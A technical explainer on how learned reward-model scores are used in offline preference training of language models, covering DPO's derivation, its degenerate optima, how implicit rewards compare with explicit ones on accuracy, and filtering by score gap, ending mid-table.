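# Learned reward scores in place of preference labels in offline alignment training

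## Preference labels, reward models and offline training

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. The model can already follow instructions, and the aim is to make it favour the better answers among the many it could give to a prompt. Usually, a person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and records which one is better. This record, called a preference label, does not include how much better the chosen response was. A reward model is a separate trained network that takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, the score.

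Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, made it possible to train a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Researchers have since reintroduced reward scores to this kind of training, sometimes to produce the labels and sometimes to replace them.

Below, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is a response. The policy, $\pi$, is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the fixed model from which training starts, normally one already trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning).

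### Collecting the comparisons

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt from best to worst (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 preference labels. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Contractors agreed about 73% of the time, so any single label is a noisy record of what people prefer.

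Annotators often record how strongly they prefer one response to another. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a common five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point version without a tie option. Developers usually reduce the answer to a winner and a loser before training. Other preference pairs come from ratings of single responses. For UltraFeedback, a public dataset, the builders paired the highest-rated response to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. In many pipelines, developers therefore discard information they had about the size of a preference.

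Most popular DPO datasets now use a strong language model as the judge, as Lambert notes, because human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. Whether the judge is a person or a model, the label is relative, so the preferred response may still be wrong, only less wrong than the other.

### From comparisons to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number, $r(x,y)$. They then need a rule that connects two such numbers to a comparison. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of preferring one response is the logistic function of the difference in rewards:

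$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Write $y_w$ for the winner of a labelled pair and $y_l$ for the loser. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because the pairs from one ranking share the same few responses. They prevented the overfitting by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training example.

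Under this formula, the score gap, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, is the logarithm of the odds that the first response wins. A gap of 0 means an even chance of winning, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 means a 95% chance. The absolute level of a score has no such meaning, because adding the same constant to both scores leaves the probability unchanged. The constant can differ from prompt to prompt, so responses to different prompts that both score 2.0 need not be equally good. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that human-written example answers averaged zero.

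A score is also only an estimate. In a separate test with the contractors split into five groups, reward models predicted the choices of contractors in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of contractors in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the contractors' rate of agreement with each other. Later reward models were trained on far more data. *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, describes using Skywork-Reward-V2, an eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs. Scores from such a model can reflect comparisons that are not in the policy's own training set.

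### The objective and its exact solution

Given a reward function, the obvious goal is a policy whose responses score highly. Pursued alone, that goal would pull the policy towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

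The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses drawn from the policy. It is zero when the two policies match and grows as they diverge. The coefficient beta ($\beta$) sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller beta lets the policy move further from the reference policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate and preserves variety in the policy's responses.

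This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For a single prompt, dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the problem of minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescaling so that the results sum to one:

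$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big).$$

With this definition the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The first term is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

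The solution is impractical to compute directly because the rescaling factor $Z(x)$, called the partition function, is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments from which models build text), there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences of ten tokens. Classical reinforcement learning from human feedback avoids the sum by trial and error. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. This works but is resource-intensive. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) count four models in memory at once, compared with two for DPO.

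### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues read the solution backwards. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives the best policy for a known reward, and it can equally give the reward for which a known policy would be best. Taking logarithms and solving for $r$ yields

$$r(x,y) = \beta\left[\log Z(x) + \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The partition function is still there, and still impossible to compute. The Bradley–Terry model, however, needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt:

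$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \beta\log Z(x).$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms are identical and cancel. The remaining terms contain only probabilities that the two language models can compute directly. Methods that train on one response at a time have no second term to cancel the first, so they need another way to handle the partition function.

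The last step replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, and fits it to the labels exactly as one would fit a reward model. Each response then has an implicit reward, written $\hat r(x,y)$: beta times the log of the policy's probability for the response divided by the reference policy's probability for it. In symbols,

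$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The DPO loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big).$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with implicit rewards in place of the reward model's scores, which is why the subtitle of the DPO paper calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

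Each training step raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. The update is proportional to $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$, a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the implicit rewards rank the loser above the winner and small when they rank the winner far above the loser. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the language model could degenerate.

### A running example

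If a reward model scores response A at 2.0 and response B at 0.5 for the same prompt, the score gap is 1.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A should then win about 82% of comparisons.

In the exact solution, the optimal policy multiplies A's reference probability by $e^{2.0/0.1} = e^{20}$ and B's by $e^{0.5/0.1} = e^{5}$, then divides both by the same unknown $Z(x)$. The ratio of A's probability to B's therefore grows by a factor of $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million. This factor applies to whole responses. Spread over 300 tokens, it is about 1.05 per token.

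DPO does not use any of this, because its training record contains only the prompt, the two texts and the fact that A beat B. The table compares this example with two others in which B has a different score.

| Score of A | Score of B | Score gap | Bradley–Terry probability that A wins | Label in the DPO data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 52% | A beats B |
| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% | A beats B |
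| 2.0 | −6.0 | 8.0 | 99.97% | A beats B |

At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so all implicit rewards are zero. Every preference pair therefore has a loss of 0.69 and an update weight of 0.5, whether the preferred response is slightly better or much better than the other.

When the implicit reward of A exceeds that of B by 1.5, the loss on a single label preferring A has fallen to 0.20 and the weight to 0.18, but training continues to widen the gap. If 100 people had judged the pair and 82 had chosen A, the average loss over their labels would be lowest at a gap of about 1.5. The loss on a single label has no such minimum, and *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) traces degenerate solutions of DPO to this feature.

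### Offline and online training

DPO in its original form is an offline method, which means that all the responses and judgements exist before training starts and stay fixed. In online training, the current policy generates new responses as it learns, and a reward model or other judge scores them. Many projects fall in between and collect a new batch of responses after each round of training.

Whether training is offline or online depends on whether the responses are fixed or freshly generated, not on the loss function or the type of judge, so adding a reward model doesn't make training online. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same family of losses to both kinds of response. Fisch and colleagues point out that with a fixed dataset, developers can compute every score once, in parallel, before training begins. Scoring a finished text is also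 much faster than generating a new one, so this approach keeps most of the simplicity of DPO.

As the policy changes, the responses in a fixed dataset resemble its own output less and less, and the dataset has no examples of mistakes that the policy has newly begun to make. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites many experiments in which training on the policy's own fresh responses did significantly better. However, according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), online preference training can only choose among responses that the model produces, so it does little to encourage good behaviour that the model almost never shows.

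Developers also combine offline and online training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an eight-billion-parameter model that its developers aligned with online DPO alone. The same recipe gave short and brittle responses in the 70-billion-parameter version, so they trained that model with offline DPO first, then online DPO. For the online stage, they kept the prompts from an existing dataset but replaced its responses with newly sampled ones. They sampled twelve responses per prompt for the small model and eight for the large one because of the cost.

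### Who wrote the offline responses

Offline datasets differ in where their text comes from. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the reference policy writes both responses and people label them. The data then match the policy closely at the start of training, but less so as training changes the policy. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) follows this pattern for writing tasks. The model's developers sampled responses from it, scored them with their own reward model and paired them for DPO with beta at 0.1, as in the running example. For safety training, they compared refusals written by people with refusals the model wrote under a special instruction, and chose the model's refusals as the winning responses.

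Other datasets contain text that the policy did not write. Rafailov and colleagues expected developers to reuse public datasets. For cases where the model that wrote the responses is unavailable, they proposed a partial remedy of first fine-tuning the reference policy on the winning responses, which brings it closer to the source of the data. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses data that is even further from the policy. For part of its dataset, a large model, Qwen3 32B, wrote every winning response and a much smaller one, Qwen3 0.6B, wrote every losing response. No judge compared the two responses, so the label assumes that the larger model writes better.

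The DPO derivation holds for any two responses to a prompt, regardless of who or what wrote them. In practice, the source of the responses may matter. DPO changes the probabilities of the responses in the dataset, and if the policy would rarely write anything like them, the effect on what it does write is uncertain. Lambert reports that experiments around Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, favoured including responses from the model being trained. Later work on Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 supported a rival view, that a large difference in quality between the preferred and rejected responses matters more than their source.

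### Four uses of a score

A reward model's score can enter offline training in four ways:

- It can label pairs: the higher score makes A the winner and B the loser, and training proceeds on that label as in ordinary DPO.
- It can set a target gap, so that training moves the difference between the implicit rewards of A and B towards 1.5, as Fisch and colleagues do.
- It can supply a soft label or a margin, meaning either a target probability such as 82% in place of a certain win, as in the work of Zhang (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, or a minimum lead that A must gain over B.
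- It can serve as a pointwise target, so that the policy learns from A and its score of 2.0 with no second response for comparison, as in the offline training that *Apertus* describes.

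## What a reward model adds when it learns from the same comparisons

A reward model trained on outside data, such as Skywork-Reward-V2, can supply information that the policy's dataset lacks. The benefit is harder to explain when the reward model learns from the same pairs DPO would have used, because the policy could have learned from those labels directly.

Information theory makes the puzzle precise. Let $P$ be people's true preferences, $D$ the labelled dataset and $r$ a reward model fitted to $D$. The reward model depends on $P$ only through $D$, so the data-processing inequality applies:

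$$I(P;r) \le I(P;D).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Fitting a model to the labels can lose information about people's preferences but cannot create any. Zhang uses this argument to question the common finding that iterative DPO often beats offline DPO, even when both start from the same dataset. In iterative DPO, the policy generates new responses in rounds, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the result. By this argument, the new responses should not help, since their labels come from the reward model rather than from people.

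The argument assumes that the reward model and the policy start from the same pretrained network. A reward model built on a larger or better network also adds what that network learned in pretraining.

Even with identical starting points, the inequality limits only how much information is available, and a training method can still use that information poorly. For example, the average of 100 noisy measurements contains no more information than the full list, but it is usually a better estimate than the last measurement alone. A reward model can therefore help if it estimates preferences more accurately than DPO does from the same labels.

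### Why DPO has degenerate optima

DPO's loss can be lowest for a very bad policy. Fisch and colleagues prove this for a simple case in which there are no prompts, no response appears in more than one pair, and the policy has a separate adjustable parameter for every response. If $\Delta_i$ is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's in pair $i$, the DPO loss is the average of $-\log\sigma(\Delta_i)$. Since no two pairs share a response, training can change each $\Delta_i$ without affecting the others. Each term falls as its $\Delta_i$ grows and approaches zero only as $\Delta_i$ goes to infinity, so every $\Delta_i$ is infinite at any global minimiser of the loss.

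This is true for every positive value of beta, which Fisch and colleagues say "cannot alter the final destination". To reach a gap of 10, the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's must grow by a factor of $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) when beta is 1, and by $e^{100}$ when beta is 0.1. Beta changes how far the policy must move to reach a given loss, but a larger gap always gives a lower loss.

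The winner's probability cannot exceed 1, so the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's can become infinite only if the loser's probability falls to zero. As a corollary, a policy is a global minimiser whenever it gives every losing response zero probability and every winning response any probability above zero. The rest of the probability can go anywhere, including to responses that never appear in the data.

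The table illustrates this with four possible responses. The dataset contains one label, A beats B, and C and D are absent from it.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.69 |
| Mostly A | 98% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Mostly C | 0.01% | 0% | 99.98% | 0.01% | 0 |

If C is nonsense, the last policy is far worse than the reference policy, yet its DPO loss is perfect.

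The KL penalty in the original objective was supposed to prevent such drift. It fails here because, in the Bradley–Terry model, a win probability of 100% corresponds to an infinite difference in reward, which no finite penalty can outweigh. If a pair has only one label, the winner won 100% of the recorded comparisons.

*Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It shows that when each prompt has two responses and one label, the policies that minimise the DPO loss do not depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of beta. The result also covers variants of DPO that replace the KL divergence with another measure of distance. When the preference probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, beta again controls how close the trained policy stays to the reference policy. In a test with three possible responses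 and known preference probabilities, DPO put all its probability on the best response when beta was tiny and returned to the reference policy when beta was large.

In practice, policies trained with DPO still resemble their reference policies. Hu and colleagues attribute this to constraints that the theory leaves out, such as stopping training early and weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. Minimizing the loss would produce the degenerate policies if training continued for long enough, but most runs stop well before that.

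The simple case also ignores that real responses share words and parameters. Fisch and colleagues therefore also study a bag-of-words policy, which picks each word independently of the others. With this policy, DPO raises the weight of words that are more common in the winner than in the loser, and lowers the weight of words that are more common in the loser. Fisch and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the winner's probability falls during training, while probability moves towards text that repeats the most distinctive winning word.

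For instance, a model might start with a vocabulary of five equally likely words. The winner is "the answer is yes" and the loser is "the answer is no". Training changes only two weights, raising that of "yes" and lowering that of "no". When each log-weight has moved by 4, "yes yes yes yes" has a probability of about 81%, while the winner's probability has fallen from 0.16% to about 0.0005%. DPO measures only the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's, which has risen from 1 to about 3,000.

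The effect is strongest when the two responses are nearly the same. This makes early stopping an awkward remedy, because stopping soon enough to avoid the effect on similar pairs may be too soon for the policy to learn from pairs that differ more.

### What finite scores change

A reward model gives each response a finite score, so the difference between two scores is also finite. If training fits the policy's implicit rewards to those scores, a gap can be too large as well as too small. For a single pair and a given probability of the winner, Fisch and colleagues show that the best probability for the loser satisfies

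$$\log \pi_\theta(y_l) = \log \pi_\theta(y_w) + \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \frac{r(y_w)-r(y_l)}{\beta}.$$

Every term on the right is finite, so the losing response keeps some probability. In the running example, where the score gap is 1.5 and beta is 0.1, the ratio of B's probability to A's falls by a factor of about 3.3 million. Any further fall would increase the loss.

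This excludes solutions in which the loser has zero probability. But the formula fixes only the ratio between A and B, so both could still lose probability to an unseen response C. The training data need to include scored responses like C to prevent that.

One objection to this account is that the reward model's loss has the same flaw, because the model also learns by minimising $-\log\sigma$ of a score gap. If it had a separate parameter for every response, its scores would also grow without limit on the same data. Its scores are finite because training ends, responses share parameters, and developers can regularise the model by adding constraints that discourage extreme fits.

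In practice, a reward model lets developers deal with overfitting before they train the policy. They can test the reward model on held-out comparisons, stop training it when it starts to overfit, and then fix its scores. They can then train the policy towards those scores for as long as necessary. Fixed scores are not necessarily accurate, however. Their usefulness depends on how well the reward model predicts preferences between responses it has not seen.

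### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

A policy trained with DPO can also rank responses, since it assigns each one an implicit reward. Researchers can train a reward model and a DPO policy on the same pairs and compare their rankings. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher reward.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained three instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, on one of three preference datasets at a time. They then tested on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets covering chat, summarisation and question answering.

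On data from the training distribution, the reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the reward model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, the reward model was more accurate in over 90% of them. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

Because datasets differ in many ways at once, Lin and colleagues also tested changes to the prompts and the responses separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the prompts from UltraFeedback, generated new answers with two versions of Llama 3 8B, and had GPT-4 compare the answers. The reward model was more accurate in both tests.

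The difference also affected later training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO on Gemma-2B, using either the reward model or the implicit reward as the labeller. They measured how often the resulting model's answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, an instruction-following test, after correcting for length. The win rate was 10.09% with offline DPO. After the second round of iterative DPO, it was 13.86% with the reward model and 11.13% with the implicit reward.

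The reward models were trained for one pass over the data, while DPO was trained for two passes at a lower learning rate, so the runs were not perfectly matched. The reward models consistently did better, but the experiments do not establish why.

### The role of token-level cues

One proposed reason a DPO policy ranks answers less accurately than a reward model is that its task is harder. A reward model only has to recognise good answers, while a DPO policy uses the same probabilities to rank answers and to write them, and writing a good answer is often harder than recognising one.

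Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) reject this explanation in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An implicit reward depends on how much a response's probability has changed, so even an extremely unlikely response can have a high one. They prove that implicit rewards can put every correct answer ahead of every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if the total probability of correct answers grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference policy produces a correct answer once in $10^{30}$ attempts, the new policy will still almost never produce one.

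Researchers trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, to distinguish correct Hamiltonian cycles from incorrect ones. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is easy to check but, as far as is known, hard to find in general. On new networks, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the reward model was 98.0% accurate. The policy whose probabilities define the implicit reward generated no correct routes.

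Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between recognising and producing answers may still affect the quality of trained policies, but this difference does not explain why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately.

Their own explanation starts with how each kind of reward uses the network. A language model turns a prompt and response into a hidden representation, a long list of numbers that tends to capture meaning. A reward model multiplies this list by a set of learned weights to get a score. If the representations are held fixed, one training step on a pair changes the score of another response $\bar y$ by

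$$\Delta r(\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \big\rangle,$$

where $h$ is a hidden representation, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive weight. The brackets denote an inner product, which is larger when two lists point in similar directions. The score of $\bar y$ rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the winner's than with the loser's. Its exact words matter only through that representation.

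The corresponding formula for an implicit reward sums a contribution from every pairing of a token in $\bar y$ with a token in the training responses. The contribution's coefficient is positive when the two tokens match and can be negative when they differ, especially if either would be plausible in the other's place. Training a policy to favour "Yes, I agree" can therefore lower the implicit reward of "Certainly, that is right", although the two mean nearly the same thing.

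In the extreme case, where each response is one token and representations are fixed, a DPO step changes only the output weights of the winning and losing tokens. Two tokens that never appear in training keep their original probabilities relative to each other, so their implicit rewards are tied and accuracy stays at 50%. A reward model can still rank them correctly if their hidden representations separate good responses from bad ones.

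To test this on full responses, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they labeled as preferred, and four that disagreed, which they labeled as rejected. After training, the reward model and the implicit reward both ranked these responses perfectly. When the researchers reworded the responses, the reward model's accuracy stayed at 100%, but the implicit reward's fell to about 2%, meaning it ranked the disagreeing response higher in nearly every reworded pair.

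They then trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data, updating all the parameters. The table gives average accuracies. For the models trained on UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, "new wording" means paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish, and "new domain" means mathematics and code. For those trained on RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset, "new wording" means a different set of mathematics responses, and "new domain" means chat and code.

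| Training data | Test data | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same distribution | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | New wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | New domain | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Same distribution | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | New wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | New domain | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The results for new wording fit the theory, but the reward model's advantage does not extend to every kind of unfamiliar data. After training on chat, the implicit reward was about ten percentage points more accurate than the reward model on mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. Their results also differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who had earlier found almost no gap on familiar data. The size of the advantage probably depends on the models and training settings.

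They also tested two other differences between the methods, and neither accounted for the gap. First, a reward model reads only the representation of the complete response, while an implicit reward also depends on the representations of unfinished text. Second, an implicit reward subtracts the reference policy's log-probability.

### A test with known preference probabilities

Accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the preferred response higher. It does not show whether a predicted win probability of 82% is correct, and human datasets rarely contain enough repeated judgements to check. Zhang avoided this problem by running a controlled experiment in which the true probabilities were known.

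The prompts came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model based on Mistral-7B supplied the gold reward, which Zhang treated as the truth and used with the Bradley–Terry model to relabel the pairs. Zhang then trained Pythia models with 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. The learned reward model and the DPO policy started from the same fine-tuned network and trained on the same relabelled pairs.

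On held-out pairs, the reward model's predicted probabilities were closer to the true ones. Zhang then sampled between 2 and 16 responses to each test prompt and had each method pick the best and worst. The reward model picked them more accurately at every number of responses. This second test resembles how iterative DPO chooses its training pairs.

Two details weaken the comparison. Zhang says the learning rate and batch size were the same in all experiments, but the detailed settings give the reward model a learning rate ten times DPO's and a batch size twice as large. DPO made only one pass over about 4,700 prompts, so its policy may have learned less. The formula for the implicit preference probability also omits beta, which was 0.05 in training. If the measured probabilities followed that formula, the differences in implicit reward would be 20 times too large, and the policy would look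 overconfident. The omission would not change which responses were chosen as best and worst, because it scales all the rewards equally.

To isolate the effect on labelling, Zhang ran three rounds of iterative DPO twice, changing only the source of the labels. Zhang then used the gold reward to compare the final policies' responses with both the reference policy's responses and the preferred responses in the dataset. The average win rate was 72.69% with labels from the reward model, 66.76% with labels from the implicit reward, and 63.26% for offline DPO. Fresh responses helped somewhat even with the weaker labels, but changing the labeller helped more.

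### Training on random labels

The most direct evidence about how the two methods use the same data comes from training them on random labels. Zhang chose the winner of each training pair at random and left the validation labels unchanged. Zhang then trained a reward model and a DPO policy, both starting from the same Pythia-1.4B network, for three passes over the data. This time the learning rate and batch size were the same, and Zhang repeated the test with several values of beta.

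The reward model's training loss stayed near the level of random guessing. DPO's training loss fell almost to zero, which means the policy had memorised the random winners. Its loss on the real validation labels rose substantially.

Zhang attributes the difference to the network's final layer. In Pythia-1.4B, the reward model's final layer has about 2,000 parameters and produces one number per response. The language model's final layer has about 103 million, and the implicit reward sums a separate log-ratio for every token. The language model therefore has many more ways to fit an individual label.

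A theorem connects this flexibility to error. Suppose that a method chooses the best-fitting preference function from a finite set $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the true one, using $n$ labelled pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average squared distance between the estimated and true preference probabilities is then at most

$$\frac{2\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The distance here is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The guarantee is weaker when the set of possible functions is larger. The theorem supports the experiment but could not replace it, because a weaker guarantee doesn't prove that the error is larger, and training a real network doesn't select from a finite set of functions.

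The random-label test suggests an answer to the original puzzle. Suppose a dataset contains 100 different pairs resembling A and B in the running example, and the response resembling A won in 82 of them. A model that cannot memorise individual labels must treat these pairs alike, and its loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.5, which corresponds to an 82% chance of winning. A model that can memorise them reaches a lower loss by assigning a large positive gap to the 82 pairs and a large negative gap to the other 18, so it does not recover the 82% rate even though the dataset contains the evidence for it.

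Reward models can memorise too, as the InstructGPT reward model did on shuffled comparisons. The random-label result comes from one small network trained for three passes on one dataset, and longer training might have changed it.

### What matched model size shows

In all three studies, the reward model and the policy behind the implicit reward started from the same network, so the reward model's advantage did not come from larger size or better pretraining. How a method turns a network's output into a reward can by itself affect accuracy.

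Matching sizes also leaves out a practical benefit of a separate reward model. Fisch and colleagues point out that the reward model can be much larger than the policy, because nobody needs to run it after training. With DPO, the network that learns the preferences is the same one that users run. A large reward model could therefore help more than these experiments found, though some of the gain would come from its size rather than from the separate score.

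It is less clear that a small reward model would help a much larger policy. Zhang cautions that the theoretical comparison does not necessarily hold when the two models differ in size. A very large policy may have much better hidden representations than a small reward model, so its implicit reward might be more accurate. The largest model in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and none of the comparisons paired a small reward model with a much larger policy.

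## Using scores to choose and label preference pairs

The simplest use of a reward model in offline training is as a replacement for the human annotator. The reward model supplies the labels, and the DPO loss stays as it is. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the policy, often five.
2. Score each response with the reward model.
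3. Take the highest-scoring response as the winner and the lowest-scoring one as the loser.
4. Discard the scores and train on the pairs with DPO.

Suppose the policy writes five responses to one prompt. A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, as in the running example, while C scores 1.9, D −0.3 and E −3.0. Pairing the best with the worst gives the label "A beats E", with a score gap of 5. Other developers pair the best response with a random one of the rest, as the developers of the chat model Zephyr did with the rated responses in UltraFeedback. The gap could then be as small as 0.1, if A is paired with C.

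Developers can also take more than one pair from each prompt. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter agent that answers questions by searching the web. For each question, they paired each of the two highest-scoring attempts with each of the two lowest-scoring ones, giving four pairs. They then dropped pairs with tied scores, which left about 21,000. *BEACON* (2025), a paper on deciding when to stop sampling, describes a pipeline with 16 responses per prompt that drops a prompt only if all 16 scores are the same.

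In many projects, a general-purpose language model, rather than a trained reward model, scores the responses on a fixed scale. The procedure is the same, but a two-point gap on a ten-point scale doesn't correspond to a fixed chance of winning, whereas a reward-score gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance under the Bradley–Terry model. Whole-number ratings also produce many ties.

### What the label leaves out

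Without the scores, the labels "A beats C" and "A beats E" don't show how strong each preference is. If the scores are right, people would prefer A to C about 52% of the time and A to E about 99.3% of the time.

*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025), which applies DPO to image generators, gives an example of four images with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. DPO treats all six possible pairs as equally clear preferences, even though the three pairs without the top image have gaps of 0.05 or less, which may be noise. In experiments with a trained reward model for images, pairs with large gaps worked better, and pairs with small gaps lowered performance.

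One might expect a large score gap to produce at least a larger first update, but it doesn't. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

The reward model's scores do not appear in it, and the weight $\sigma(\cdot)$ starts at 0.5 for every pair regardless of the score gap, as Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) point out for their experiments in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*.

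The score gap can affect the first gradient only through the choice of texts. The expression in brackets is the direction that makes the winner more likely minus the direction that makes the loser more likely, so whatever the two texts have in common tends to cancel. If C is nearly a copy of A, little may remain, whereas E may differ from A in many ways. But two responses can also have similar scores and very different wording, and then the update can be large even though the preference is close to 50/50.

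### Filtering by score gap

A developer can remove pairs with small gaps before discarding the scores. A minimum gap of 2 would remove "A beats C" and keep "A beats E". The remaining labels are more reliable, because treating a 99.3% preference as certain is a much smaller error than treating a 52% preference that way.

The filter only partly fixes the problem. Pairs with gaps of 2 and 5 still get identical labels. The filter also removes comparisons between two good answers, which may be the most useful for improving a strong policy, and it can discard a lot of data.

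Tsai and colleagues measured this drawback in a study of Direct Nash Optimization, a method that repeats the sampling, rating and pairing steps in rounds and trains with DPO after each round. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o wrote one response itself and rated it and the policy's responses from 0 to 6. A response needed a rating of at least 5 to be the winner in a pair. After three rounds, the researchers compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's on AlpacaEval 2.0, using GPT-4o as the judge again and correcting for length.

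| Minimum rating gap | Selected pairs | Average rating of losers | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.60% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.72% |
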